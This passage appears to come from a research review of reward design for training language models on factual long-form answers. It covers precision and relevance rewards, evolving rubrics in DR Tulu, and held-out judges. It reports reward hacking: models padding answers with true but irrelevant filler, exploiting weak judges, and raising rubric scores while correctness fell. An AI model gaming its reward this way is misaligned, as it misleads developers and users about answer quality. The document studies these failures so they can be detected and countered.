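| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
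| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at the factuality scores would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points, which makes it the best-supported remedy here.

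The independent repeat by Amatya and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. In their first run, which left out the relevance term, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual questions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. A second run that included the relevance term showed the same pattern. This was too little training to refute the original result, but nobody outside the original team has confirmed it yet.

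They also counted filler, meaning claims that are true but do not address the question. The reward went up with the amount of filler because the precision term outweighed the relevance term. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies by the model trained with this reward. The other models that wrote at length used at least as much, so the repeat shows that the reward fails to discourage filler, but not that the reward caused it.

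A stricter remedy would count a claim only if it is both supported and relevant. In the Suez example, this would reduce C's first term from 0.94 to 4/31, or 0.13. Amatya and colleagues used such a filter to score finished models and propose rewards of this kind for future work. Their filter would need improvement first, because human labels matched 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. A policy trained with it might learn to omit useful background as well as filler.

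Another option is a binary reward, where a search-based check gives the whole answer one of two values. *Only Say What You Know* uses this in one of its baselines. If a single error loses the entire reward, filler cannot make up for it. However, every extra claim then puts the whole reward at risk, so this version could strengthen the incentive to write short answers.

### Rubrics that change during training

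For research reports, developers can use rubrics as rewards instead of checking every claim. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent this way. The rubric for each question changes as the agent learns:

1. Before training, a language model searches for the question and writes a first set of criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
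2. The agent researches the question several times and writes a report each time.
3. The language model compares the reports and the evidence behind them, then adds criteria. Positive ones reward useful findings that the rubric lacks, and negative ones penalize faults it has noticed.
4. A judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.
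5. The system removes added criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate the reports most.

The judge gets its evidence through the rubric, much as in DREAM, and does no searching of its own. Training also uses smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Its scores rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on questions about scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2), from 38.1 to 52.8 on HealthBench, from 68.5 to 75.7 on ResearchQA and from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench.

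To find out how much the search contributed, the team trained an earlier version for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. One was a general rubric that was the same for every question. The model wrote the other two kinds, closed-book rubrics from memory and search-based rubrics from search results.

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
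| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

All three rubrics brought large gains on ScholarQA-CS2, whose questions resembled the training questions, and search made little difference there. Search helped mainly on the other three benchmarks, where the general and closed-book rubrics lowered every score and the search-based rubrics prevented most of the losses.

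Letting the rubrics change added as many as two more points over 2,500 steps, and the gap widened as training went on. The negative criteria also reduced some faults that nobody had predicted. In a small experiment with one question that asked for a survey paper, the agent began to include Python code in its answers. The code became less common after the system added a criterion against irrelevant code.

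These rewards don't require an especially strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the rubrics and scored the reports, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did this work. But Shao and colleagues found that the run with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect this is partly because the training judge differs from the benchmarks' judges.

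### Held-out judges

A held-out judge scores the policy's answers but plays no part in its training, so the policy cannot learn that judge's particular weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three held-out judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. None of the judges searched for evidence.

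Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Both judges made much the same mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. A search tool wouldn't correct most of these mistakes, because they come from misreading the answer.

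Developers can use held-out scores to decide when to stop training. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The team also found a warning sign that takes less compute, which compares the probability the policy assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

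A held-out judge can still miss a problem if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred it to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when scoring with the rubrics. When the panel compared the answers without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

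A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. A claim checker could supply the missing penalty for false statements, but it would not address the loss of conciseness.

The benchmarks in the *DR Tulu* study also rely heavily on rubrics, so their scores could hide a similar decline. Judges who have not seen the rubrics could check for this by comparing reports from before and after training.

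### Human spot checks

None of these studies measured whether human checks during training reduce exploitation. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that such checks can be useful, since it found that VeriScore tends to reject true claims. But the checks also have limits, as the audit's two annotators agreed on only 78% of the 300 items, and both thought that 24 of the items were not claims.

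Checking claims one at a time would not expose an answer like C in the Suez example, because nearly all its claims are correct. People should also compare whole answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which. Chen and colleagues left out human evaluation because of its cost, citing an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer. But about 130 comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in win rate as large as the one after DPO, to 37.8%. Even at $4 for each of the 260 answers, the comparisons would cost about $1,000.
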